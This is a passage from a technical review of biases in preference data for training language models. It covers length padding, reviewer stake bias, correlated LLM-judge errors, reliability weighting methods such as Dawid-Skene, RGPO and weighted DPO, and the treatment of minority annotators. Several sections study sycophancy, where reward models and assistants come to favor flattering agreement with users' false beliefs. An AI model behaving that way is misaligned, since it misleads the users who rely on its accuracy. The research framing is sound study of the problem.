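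- the same author rated both reviews of the same paper,
- the longer review was at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter one,
- at least two other people had rated each review, and their average ratings for the two were within 1 point of each other.

A 1-point tolerance allows some difference in quality, and authors may notice mistakes in a critical review that outsiders miss. But ratings by non-authors showed no strong trend with the review's recommendation, so the critical reviews are unlikely to have been simply worse. Asking more coauthors would not remove this bias, because the same rejection disappoints all of them.

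A chatbot user who has just stated an opinion is in a similar position. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) conjectures that reward models favor agreement more when the people who write the prompts also rate the responses, since they may share the misconceptions in their prompts. PRISM collects ratings this way. The conjecture is untested, but a developer could test it by having both the prompt writers and other annotators rate the same pairs of responses.

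### Flattery

For prompts that contain a false belief, Shapira and colleagues work out when training on ratings makes a reward model reward agreement more than correction. They divide the possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. If a Bradley-Terry model can fit the raters' choices, it gives agreeing responses a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one are positive.

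One kind of response can have a higher average reward even if the other kind usually wins. Suppose raters compare one correction with ten agreeing responses. They prefer nine of the ten to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. The log-odds of beating the correction are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is −0.09. The learned reward therefore favors correction on average, although agreement wins more often than not.

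Optimization then magnifies any gap. If the original language model agrees with the user with probability $p$, and the average reward for agreement exceeds that for correction by $\Delta$, weak optimization of strength $\beta$ changes the probability of agreement by about

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

The change is largest when the model is equally likely to agree or correct, and it is close to zero when the model reliably does one or the other.

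To measure the gap in public reward models, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-reward response from a larger sample made agreement with the user more likely on those prompts and less likely on the rest. Because these experiments start from already trained reward models, they confirm the effect of the gap but do not show that biased raters caused it.

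Randomized experiments show how an assistant's behavior affects users' ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a sycophantic assistant raised users' ratings of response quality by 0.62 points. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of the same model, either to discuss policy or to get help writing emails. In a separate test where simulated users pushed back, the version instructed to put accuracy first was 81.9% accurate, compared with 59.6% for the default version. But participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. The quality of their finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

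But more flattery does not always raise ratings. Naveed and Fain found that making the assistant more sycophantic than its default did not significantly raise ratings, though the default already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that ratings were higher for neutral or affirmative responses than for critical ones, but fell when the flattery became strong. Both experiments changed the assistant's whole manner, so some of the effect may come from ordinary politeness, which people can reasonably value.

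Participants in Naveed and Fain's experiments rated an assistant they were talking to, while the annotators for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* judged other people's conversations and chose the flattering version only about half the time. The difference fits the conjecture about raters with a stake, but the studies also differ in many other ways.

### Measuring and correcting the bias

An annotation project could copy the NeurIPS trial by padding a random half of its responses and comparing each version with the same opponent. Suppose the original wins 50% of these comparisons and the padded version wins 60%. The padding then adds $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, units of reward. With 400 comparisons per version, the 10-point difference in win rates would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

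Knowing the size of the bias makes it easier to correct. A common correction adds length to the Bradley-Terry model as a covariate:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)+\gamma(\ell_A-\ell_B)\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is a measure of length, such as the logarithm of the word count, and $\gamma$ is its effect on the choice. After training, the developer keeps $r$ and drops the length term. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) similarly splits the reward into a quality part and a length part and also balances the training sample by length.

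When estimated from ordinary preference data, $\gamma$ also includes the value of any useful detail that tends to come with length. The padding trial avoids this by adding only empty words. If the padding tripled the length in the example above, $\gamma$ would be $0.41/\log 3$, or about 0.37, and a developer could fix it at that value before training. This approach extends the review trial by analogy, and it would correct only for empty words like those in the padding.

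Matched pairs remove the need for a formula that links length to reward, but it is hard to make two responses that differ only in length. Language models often fix typos when asked only to change the length or tone, so comparing a rewrite with the original also measures the effect of the typos. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves this by rewriting twice. To test the effect of length on a short response, for example, the method lengthens it, shortens the result, and compares the two rewrites. Typos have been fixed in both, so they don't affect the comparison. The method assumes that lengthening and shortening have the same side effects, which could be false if shortening a text also removes content.

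Developers can also train on altered pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* adds the unwanted feature to the rejected response and trains the reward model to prefer the original chosen one. This reduced disagreement with the human majority by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 3.4 for length, but disagreement for flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models already preferred flattery less than people did, so the extra training moved them further from people's choices. Whether that is a failure depends on whether people's preference for flattery is itself the bias to remove.

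For raters with a stake, Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations*, use the fact that organizers know each rater's outcome. They assume only that a better outcome never makes the bias less favorable. For the rating $y_{ij}$ that rater $j$ gives item $i$, they estimate the quality $x_i$ and the bias $b_{ij}$ by solving

$$\min_{x,b}\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-x_i-b_{ij})^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}b_{ij}^2,$$

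subject to that ordering of the biases. A very large $\lambda$ sets the biases to zero and gives plain averages. At $\lambda=0$, the method explains as much as it can through bias. To choose between these extremes, it checks how well each value of $\lambda$ predicts held-out ratings from raters with similar outcomes.

Suppose two reviewers write equally good reviews. Reviewer 1 gives two papers an 8 and a 7, and their authors rate the reviews 5.5 and 4.5. Reviewer 2 gives a 6 and a 5, and receives ratings of 3.5 and 2.5. The plain averages are 5 and 3. At $\lambda=0$, the method finds the smallest biases that respect the ordering and explain all the ratings. It estimates the reviewers' quality at 4.5 and 3.5, which halves the false gap. It can't remove the rest because the ordering doesn't determine how much more favorable the bias should be for a better outcome.

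Wang and colleagues support the method with proofs and simulations, and applying it to preference data would extend it by analogy. It would also require people with opposite views to rate the same response. If only the user who wrote the prompt rates the response, the response either agrees with that user or corrects them, so there are no ratings under the other outcome to compare.

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead, by subtracting a penalty when a response agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common than it was in the original model. This requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement. They prove that the correction is the smallest that works, but have not measured how it affects the model's other abilities.

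### When longer is better

One objection to length corrections is that a full answer is often better than a brief one. This doesn't apply to the padding in the NeurIPS trial, because the researchers added no content, but the trial doesn't justify penalizing all long responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two corrections, balancing the data by length and separating length from quality in the reward model, each lowered overall accuracy on preference data. Each also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response. Some of this loss could come from removing bias as intended, since accuracy is measured against the annotators' choices, which may contain the same bias. But some prompts do call for long answers, and a correction that ignores this will fail on them.

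*One Bias After Another* (2026) offers a better target, which is that length should not affect the reward when correctness stays the same. It tests this on school mathematics problems, where both short and long solutions can be right. An older reward model scored wordy answers higher, while some of the newest ones overcorrected and penalized them. The target is harder to apply in subjects without checkable answers, because someone has to decide whether the extra words add anything.

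Tests can also favor overcorrection. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a set of pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and a model that always scores the shorter response higher would do well on it. Detecting this would require a matching set in which people preferred the longer response for good reason.

### Why LLM judges are wrong together

Replacing several people with several language models looks like a way to get many independent opinions cheaply. But models can share errors on particular items even if they have no constant bias. Let $v$ be the variance of each judge's error and $\rho$ the correlation between two judges' errors. The mean squared error of the average is

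$$\rho v+\frac{(1-\rho)v}{n}=\frac{v}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The term $\rho v$ replaces $b^2$ and does not shrink as the panel grows. The effective number of judges, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared error among model judges on preference data with trusted labels. Their ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent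 to 1.4 independent judges.

Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found the same. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. This doesn't seem to be mainly because good models fail only on the hardest items. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between leading models hardly changed on one of their two datasets and fell only slightly on the other.

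Unanimous agreement among judges is much weaker evidence when they share biases than when their errors are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models classified how pairs of sentences relate to each other. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Developers who keep only the preference pairs on which every judge agrees will remove many mistakes made by individual judges but keep the mistakes that all the judges share.

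A panel can do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it. Methods that weight judges by their estimated accuracy helped little in Kohli's tests. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

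Kohli estimates that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on these tasks, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. But the comparison favors people, because the majority vote of 100 people served as the correct answer. Any mistake that most people make counts as correct, so this test can't detect the kind of bias found with the padded reviews.

Models also share biases of their own. The LLM judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose flattering responses about 75–85% of the time, far more often than people did. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. Having a language model rewrite the papers, without new research, raised the AI scores by 0.45 points. The rewriting model had seen the first AI review, so it may have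 addressed some of the criticisms as well as polishing the style.

A developer who replaces three annotators with three leading models may therefore gain accuracy on each judgment but lose most of the benefit of having three. Adding weaker models restores some independence but can lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five open-weight ones and found that the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies. They recommend measuring the judges' accuracy and shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, and using those examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. If people label the examples, the labelers' shared biases need a separate check, such as the padding trial.

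## Weighting raters by estimated reliability

A developer can use a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate each judge, annotator or reviewer is, and then give the more accurate ones more weight. If raters make independent mistakes and the developer knows how accurate each one is, an exact formula gives the best weights. Preference data rarely meet either condition, and methods that estimate accuracy without trusted examples have to rely on how well raters agree.

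### The best weight for a known accuracy

Suppose that one of two responses is really better, that A and B are equally likely to be that one, and that rater $j$ picks it with probability $p_j$. A vote for A is then $p_j/(1-p_j)$ times as likely if A is better as it would be if B were better. When raters' mistakes are independent, these ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote for A adds

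$$w_j=\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

and each vote for B subtracts it. A positive total means that A is more likely to be the better response. Always choosing the more likely response leads to the fewest mistakes, so no other rule beats this weighted vote. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush and call independence the only truly restrictive assumption.

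Three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first rater outweighs the other two together. If the first picks A and both others pick B, the odds still favor A by 4 to 1. The weighted vote therefore always follows the first rater and is right 90% of the time, while a majority vote is right only 79%. A majority vote would need about 40 raters with an accuracy of 0.6 to match the first rater.

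The two weaker raters still affect how confident one should be in the first rater's choice, which is right 95% of the time when both agree with it and 80% of the time when neither does. A developer could train on these probabilities instead of a single winner. A rater with an accuracy of 0.5 gets a weight of zero. One with an accuracy of 0.3 gets −0.85, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

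The formula is risky when the accuracy estimate comes from a short test. A rater who answers all five test questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich note that no rule is best for every set of unknown accuracies. A cautious option is to weight each rater by estimated accuracy minus 0.5, which works even after a single test question but can't take full advantage of one outstanding rater. Another is to start from a prior belief that all accuracies are equally likely, which gives a rater with $k$ correct answers out of $m$ a weight of $\log\frac{k+1}{m-k+1}$. That is 1.79 after five correct answers out of five and 3.93 after fifty out of fifty, so a short perfect record gets a smaller weight than a long one, as with shrinkage.

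### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Most preference pairs have no known right answer, so a developer has to estimate each rater's accuracy from the labels. Agreement with one other person is a poor measure of accuracy. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who rate experts by how often they expect to agree with them. If a judge is right 60% of the time, an expert who is right 90% of the time will agree with that judge on only 58% of questions. Treating 58% as the expert's accuracy would give the expert a weight of 0.32 instead of 2.20.

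With three or more raters, the pattern of agreement can reveal the accuracies. Suppose that each rater is equally accurate whichever response is better, and let $c_j=2p_j-1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If raters $j$ and $k$ err independently and agree on a share $a_{jk}$ of pairs, then $2a_{jk}-1=c_jc_k$. In the example above, rater 1 agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and they agree with each other on 52%. Therefore

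$$c_1^2=\frac{(c_1c_2)(c_1c_3)}{c_2c_3}=\frac{0.16\times0.16}{0.04}=0.64,$$

which gives $c_1=0.8$ and an accuracy of 0.9.

The Dawid-Skene algorithm, which the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, extends this idea to many raters, more than two answers and lopsided errors. It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table whose entry $C_{tk}$ is the probability that the rater gives answer $k$ when the right answer is $t$. For preference data, the answers might be "A is better", "tie" and "B is better". The algorithm works as follows:

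1. Guess the labels. For each pair, take the share of raters who gave an answer as the probability that it is right.
2. Estimate each rater's confusion matrix. Among the pairs whose right answer seems to be $t$, find the share on which the rater answered $k$. A pair with a 70% chance of being $t$ counts as 0.7 of a pair.
3. Update the labels. Let $\pi_t$ be the overall share of pairs whose right answer is $t$, and $y_{ij}$ rater $j$'s answer on pair $i$. The new probability that $t$ is right for pair $i$ is proportional to $\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$.
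4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

Each round fits the observed answers at least as well as the one before, though the algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best overall. The matrices capture raters' habits as well as their accuracy. For instance, a rater who avoids choosing has large entries in the tie column, which makes their ties weak evidence. Step 3 is the same as the log-odds vote when there are two equally common answers and errors are equally likely in both directions.

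### When the estimates go wrong

The algorithm assumes that every item has one right answer, that raters err independently, and that each rater's error rates are the same on every item. Correlated errors can make it rank worse raters above better ones. Suppose raters 2 and 3 are still right 60% of the time, but both like long answers and so agree on 70% of pairs instead of 52%. The calculation above now puts their accuracy at 82% and rater 1's at 63%. Raters 2 and 3 then outvote rater 1 whenever they agree, and the resulting labels are right 72% of the time, compared with 90% for rater 1 alone. This may help explain why Kohli gained so little from weighting language models, whose errors were strongly correlated.

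Agreement also can't distinguish a group of mostly accurate raters from a group of mostly wrong ones. If every accuracy $p_j$ became $1-p_j$ and every right answer were reversed, the observed labels would be just as likely. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) learns a signed weight $\alpha_k$ for each rater and models the rater's choices as $\sigma\big(\alpha_k(r_A-r_B)\big)$. A negative weight lets the model learn from a rater who is consistently wrong. But reversing the sign of every weight and every reward leaves the fit unchanged, so the method needs reliable raters to outnumber misleading ones. When they did, it found the right direction in about 99% of synthetic tests. The other experiments used simulated control tasks, so any benefit for text annotation is inferred by analogy.

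Items also differ in difficulty, and a rater who gets many close calls will look less accurate than one who gets easy pairs. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that sets the probability of a correct answer to $\sigma(\alpha_m\beta_i)$, where $\alpha_m$ is the rater's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the item is. When $\beta_i$ is close to zero, even the best raters are guessing, so a mistake on that item barely lowers a rater's estimated ability.

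### Reliability weights in preference training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid-Skene algorithm to preference data. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), infers a label for each pair, drops the pairs labeled as ties, and trains a language model on the rest. Each annotator's reliability score is the average of the diagonal of their confusion matrix. RGPO gives a pair more weight in training when reliable annotators agree on the winner, from 0.50 for an even split to 0.88 for unanimity.

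They tested RGPO on the helpfulness labels of MultiPref (10,461 pairs and 227 annotators) and HelpSteer2 (11,824 pairs). They combined it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and with the related methods SimPO and IPO. The baselines chose each winner by an unweighted vote and also dropped ties. The table gives the win rates of models based on Llama-3-8B against older GPT-4 models on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard.

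| Training | AlpacaEval 2, plain vote | AlpacaEval 2, RGPO | Arena-Hard, plain vote | Arena-Hard, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 41.8% |

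RGPO did better in every row, usually by one to three points. The gain was larger for SimPO on HelpSteer2, where training on the plain vote had badly damaged the model. Even with RGPO, that model's Arena-Hard score stayed below the 36.9% that Llama-3-8B scored before any of this training. Results were more mixed with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. On MultiPref, SimPO gained 7 points on AlpacaEval 2, but Arena-Hard scores fell by 1.1 points with DPO and 0.4 with IPO.

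Part of the gain may come from dropping doubtful pairs rather than from estimating raters' reliability. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% for the plain vote. As a check, Huang and colleagues kept the plain vote and dropped the pairs on which annotators had reported the least confidence. With DPO, this gained 1.5 points on Arena-Hard, compared with 2.9 for RGPO, and 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 2.8. Dropping the pairs with the closest votes would have been a stricter test, because it uses annotators' disagreement without estimating their reliability.

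The reliability scores also have weaknesses. The lowest scores on MultiPref belonged mainly to annotators with very few labels. Shrinkage would reduce this problem. Because the score averages over three possible answers, annotators who never declare a tie can't score above 0.67, however well they choose between responses. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as one person, which makes the gains on that dataset poor evidence that the method can identify reliable individuals.

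### A weight for each comparison

Dawid-Skene needs several labels per item, and many preference pairs have only one. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 to each comparison instead of to each rater. If the model being trained would make the reported choice with probability $P_i$, the method sets the probability of the label to

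$$w_iP_i+(1-w_i)(1-P_i).$$

At $w_i=1$ this is ordinary DPO, at 0.5 the pair has no influence, and at 0 the method reverses the label.

With unrestricted weights, the method could discount any label, so it penalizes each departure from 1. It first trains with ordinary DPO and then compares each label with the trained model's own preference. A label keeps its full weight unless the model's preference contradicts it by more than a cutoff. In the language-model tests, the cutoff was 0.85 on a scale where the typical spread of the model's preferences is 1. On that scale, a label contradicted by 2 would get a weight of 0.66 on the first pass. The method then trains with the new weights and repeats the comparison.

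Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how reliably anyone can detect a reversed label from that label alone. Even if we knew the true reward gap $d$ between two responses, and the label was as likely to be reversed as not, the best test for a reversal would be wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. The error is higher on close pairs because mistakes there are harder to distinguish from ordinary differences of opinion.

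To test the method, they reversed a randomly chosen share of 19,852 labels from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from GPT-4, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the altered data. The table gives each method's win rate against ordinary DPO trained on the unaltered labels. Among the competing methods, rDPO corrects for a known overall error rate, and PLC-DPO corrects individual comparisons by a fixed rule.

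| Labels reversed | DPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Correcting individual comparisons clearly helped, but weighted DPO did no better overall than PLC-DPO. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from finding bad labels. Weighted DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the others, and it beat ordinary DPO even when no labels had been reversed. It may have corrected errors already in UltraFeedback, or training less on pairs that are hard for the model may itself help.

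Random reversals are also easier to correct than patterned ones, which the model can learn as if they were real preferences. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, the method's relative error was 0.38 with random reversals and 0.53 when the reversals depended on an irrelevant feature, compared with 0.63 and 0.67 for ordinary DPO.

### Test questions and pay

Test questions with known answers measure accuracy more directly. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends hidden questions that have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. Candidates can come from the pairs where a reward model's predictions are most certain, and experts can then check them. Among the most certain tenth of pairs, the model's predictions matched more than 90% of the human labels on most of the six datasets examined.

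In an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site that recruits study participants, the researchers compared these hidden questions with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who answered all the test questions correctly were more accurate on the remaining pairs than those who missed any, and this gap was larger for the hidden questions than for the attention checks.

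Even a short test can catch an annotator who often guesses. Suppose the pass mark is 17 out of 20 and a careful annotator gets 95% of the questions right. That annotator passes about 98% of the time, while one who is careful on half the questions and guesses on the rest passes about 16% of the time. But the test leaves out close calls by design, so it measures attention better than judgment. If a reward model chooses the questions and nobody checks them, the test may also penalize people for disagreeing with that model.

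Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why pairs of responses that are hard to choose between make bad test questions. Suppose a careful annotator and an expert would each choose response A with a probability of 60%. They will agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% for an annotator who guesses. If both probabilities are 90%, they will agree 82% of the time. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test would need to inspect 100 to 500 pairs to tell a fully careful annotator from one who sometimes guesses. If experts have to label that many test pairs, a company might as well hire them to do the labelling. A cheaper option is to show annotators some pairs twice and see whether they repeat their choices.

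Both papers also consider how pay should depend on these checks. A bonus for reaching a fixed mark encourages annotators to work just hard enough to reach it. In theory, pay that rises steadily with measured quality works better. With $n$ checks, the company's loss from not seeing the annotator's effort shrinks like $1/n$ under steadily rising pay, but only like $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ with a single bonus. These results assume that annotators weigh pay against effort. The Prolific experiment doesn't test these results because it compared types of question, not types of payment.

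### Can peer review identify its good reviewers?

Peer reviewers can also be given test questions. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* describes a 1998 study in which reviewers received an invented manuscript with known flaws and editors rated their reviews. The ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws the reviewers reported. Such tests are expensive, so conferences and funders usually rely on someone's opinion of each review. In a survey of 30 funding organizations, more than 60% evaluated the quality of every review as standard practice.

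Opinions of review quality are noisy. When two evaluators at NeurIPS 2022 each rated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better 28–32% of the time, not counting ties, compared with 50% for random scores. The study's variance estimates imply that only about a third of the variance in a single area chair's rating comes from the quality of the review, and the rest from the area chair's strictness and personal view of that review. Since most reviewers write only a few reviews per conference, weights based on these ratings would be unreliable. Weights for annotators should be more reliable because annotators have longer records.

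Seniority is a weak substitute for estimated reliability. At NeurIPS 2020, area chairs rated less experienced reviewers slightly higher than experienced ones. At ICML 2020, they rated a group of newly recruited and trained reviewers higher than the standard pool.

Self-reported confidence isn't much better. Shah and colleagues found that confidence at NIPS 2016 rose with seniority and was higher among invited reviewers than among volunteers. But the invited reviewers did not agree with each other significantly more often than the volunteers did. The test was weak, because the volunteers had only about 40 comparisons per criterion, too few to rule out a 10-percentage-point difference. By analogy, an annotation project shouldn't give extra weight to senior or confident annotators without checking that they are more accurate.

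### The cost to minority views

The main objection to reliability weights is that they reduce the influence of people with unusual preferences. Suppose everyone wants the same thing on 80% of pairs, while on the other 20% a 70% majority wants a short answer and a 30% minority wants a detailed one. All annotators are equally careful and misreport their own preference 2% of the time. If the algorithm takes the majority's answer as correct, majority annotators will have an estimated accuracy of 98% and a weight of 3.89, while minority annotators will have an estimated accuracy of 79% and a weight of 1.31.

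On the disputed pairs, the minority's share of the total weight falls from 30% to 13%. With the 2% of misreports included, a Bradley-Terry model trained on the weighted votes would fit a reward gap of 1.81 in favor of the short answer, compared with 0.81 under equal weights. The minority also loses influence on the pairs where its members are as accurate as everyone else.

Methods that judge labels by the model's own preferences have the same problem. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of MultiPref's annotators during training and lowers the estimate for those whose labels conflict with the model's evolving preferences. The paper calls these annotators noisy, but a consistent minority could produce the same pattern. Huang and colleagues respond that the "true preference" in RGPO is only a statistical summary and does not imply one objectively correct answer. Even if so, the weights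 still reduce the influence of anyone who departs from that summary.

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the objection applies to only some annotation projects. The annotators' role may be to extend the developer's judgment to new cases, to provide evidence, or to exercise authority as representatives of the public. Testing them for agreement makes sense if they are standing in for the developer or reporting on facts, but not if their role is to show what the public wants or to decide on its behalf, because their differences are then part of the answer.

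OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they generally screened out annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate dimensions and treating each according to its purpose. A developer could then weight annotators by accuracy when they judge factual correctness but not when they judge tone. This seems right, but it requires separate labels for each dimension, which most preference data lack.

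Other papers would change how developers measure or use reliability. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting annotators by how consistent they are with themselves. Careful annotators who disagree with the majority would keep their weight, but so would someone who always picks the longer answer. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests that on subjective tasks, such as detecting offensive language, annotators from minority groups could be given higher quality scores. Those scores would reflect a decision about whose views should count rather than an estimate of accuracy.

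Another reply is to stop looking for a single label. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) trains a model to predict each annotator's answers separately, and this model matched or beat the baselines on seven subjective tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree, and a developer could estimate reliability within each group.

Before reducing anyone's weight, a developer can check whether low-scoring annotators disagree with the majority on the same pairs. In the example above, two minority annotators with an estimated accuracy of 79% would both disagree with the majority on about 4% of pairs if their errors were independent. Because they share a preference, they would both do so on about 19%. A large overlap shows that their disagreements aren't random noise, though it doesn't prove that they are right, since they may share a misconception.

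## Disagreement that is not error

An annotator who disagrees with the majority may have made a mistake, may have no settled preference, or may hold a stable preference that other people don't share. Comparing annotators with each other can reveal a shared minority view, but it can't show whether any one of them meant the answer they gave. To find that out, a developer has to ask the same annotator again.

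*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of a slip and of an unsettled preference in PRISM. A chatbot repeated a user's prompt word for word instead of answering it, and the same rater scored this response 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The 47 was probably a slip. Another rater scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and it is hard to imagine a preference that would explain all three.

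An example from *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a stable difference. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may prefer the answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another may prefer 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. If each gives the same answer again a month later, neither has made a mistake.

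| | Slip | No settled preference | Different stable preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | One answer stands out from the rest | Answers vary | Each rater repeats their own answer |
| Reverse the order of the responses | Little effect | The choice may follow the position | Each rater picks the same response |
| Reword the question | Little effect | The choice may follow the wording | Each rater picks the same response |
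| Ask the rater to check the answer | The rater withdraws it | The rater may defend either answer | Each rater defends their own |

Two answers often aren't enough to identify a slip. We can call the 47 a slip only because the response was plainly useless. If the response's quality were less obvious, a developer would need a third answer.

Showing a rater the same two responses in reverse order can reveal a preference for position, because someone who picks the left-hand response both times has chosen each response once. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They favored the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

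*VariErr NLI* (2024) has annotators identify their own errors. Four annotators labelled how pairs of sentences relate and explained each label. They then read everyone's explanations, including their own, and approved or rejected each one. A label counts as an error if the annotators who chose it reject every explanation they gave for it. Otherwise it counts as real variation. One weakness is that some annotators may abandon a reasonable answer after reading what the others wrote.

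### How often people repeat their choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small repeat test in which ten people compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", but the 58.6% comes from only 29 comparisons, too few to distinguish it from chance.

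Disagreement between two raters is evidence of different preferences only if it exceeds each rater's disagreement with themselves. A rater who picks their favored response with probability $p$ each time, independently of the previous choice, will repeat their choice with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 68% when $p$ is 0.8. Two raters who both favor the same response with that probability will also agree with each other 68% of the time. If two raters each repeat 90% of their own choices but agree with each other on only 60% of response pairs, they probably have different preferences. Few preference datasets contain the repeated items needed to make this comparison.

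Wu used another test of how firmly people hold their choices. Fifty participants compared AI responses and then explained their decisions. In four trials per participant, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

People often gave reasons for a choice they had not made, so the experiment is better evidence against relying on written explanations than against the choices themselves. It doesn't mean that 91% of the choices were arbitrary, because the page displayed only one response, and a participant could have had a real preference but forgotten which text it belonged to. Some explanations fit the original choice better than the swapped one.

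### Testing whether answers reflect preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check preference validity, meaning whether an answer reflects a preference the rater really holds, before deciding how to combine answers. They distinguish four kinds of answer and recommend a different treatment for each:

- A non-attitude comes from someone with no preference on the matter. Developers should discard it or give it less weight.
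- A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It contains some information, but developers should improve the question and interpret the answer with caution.
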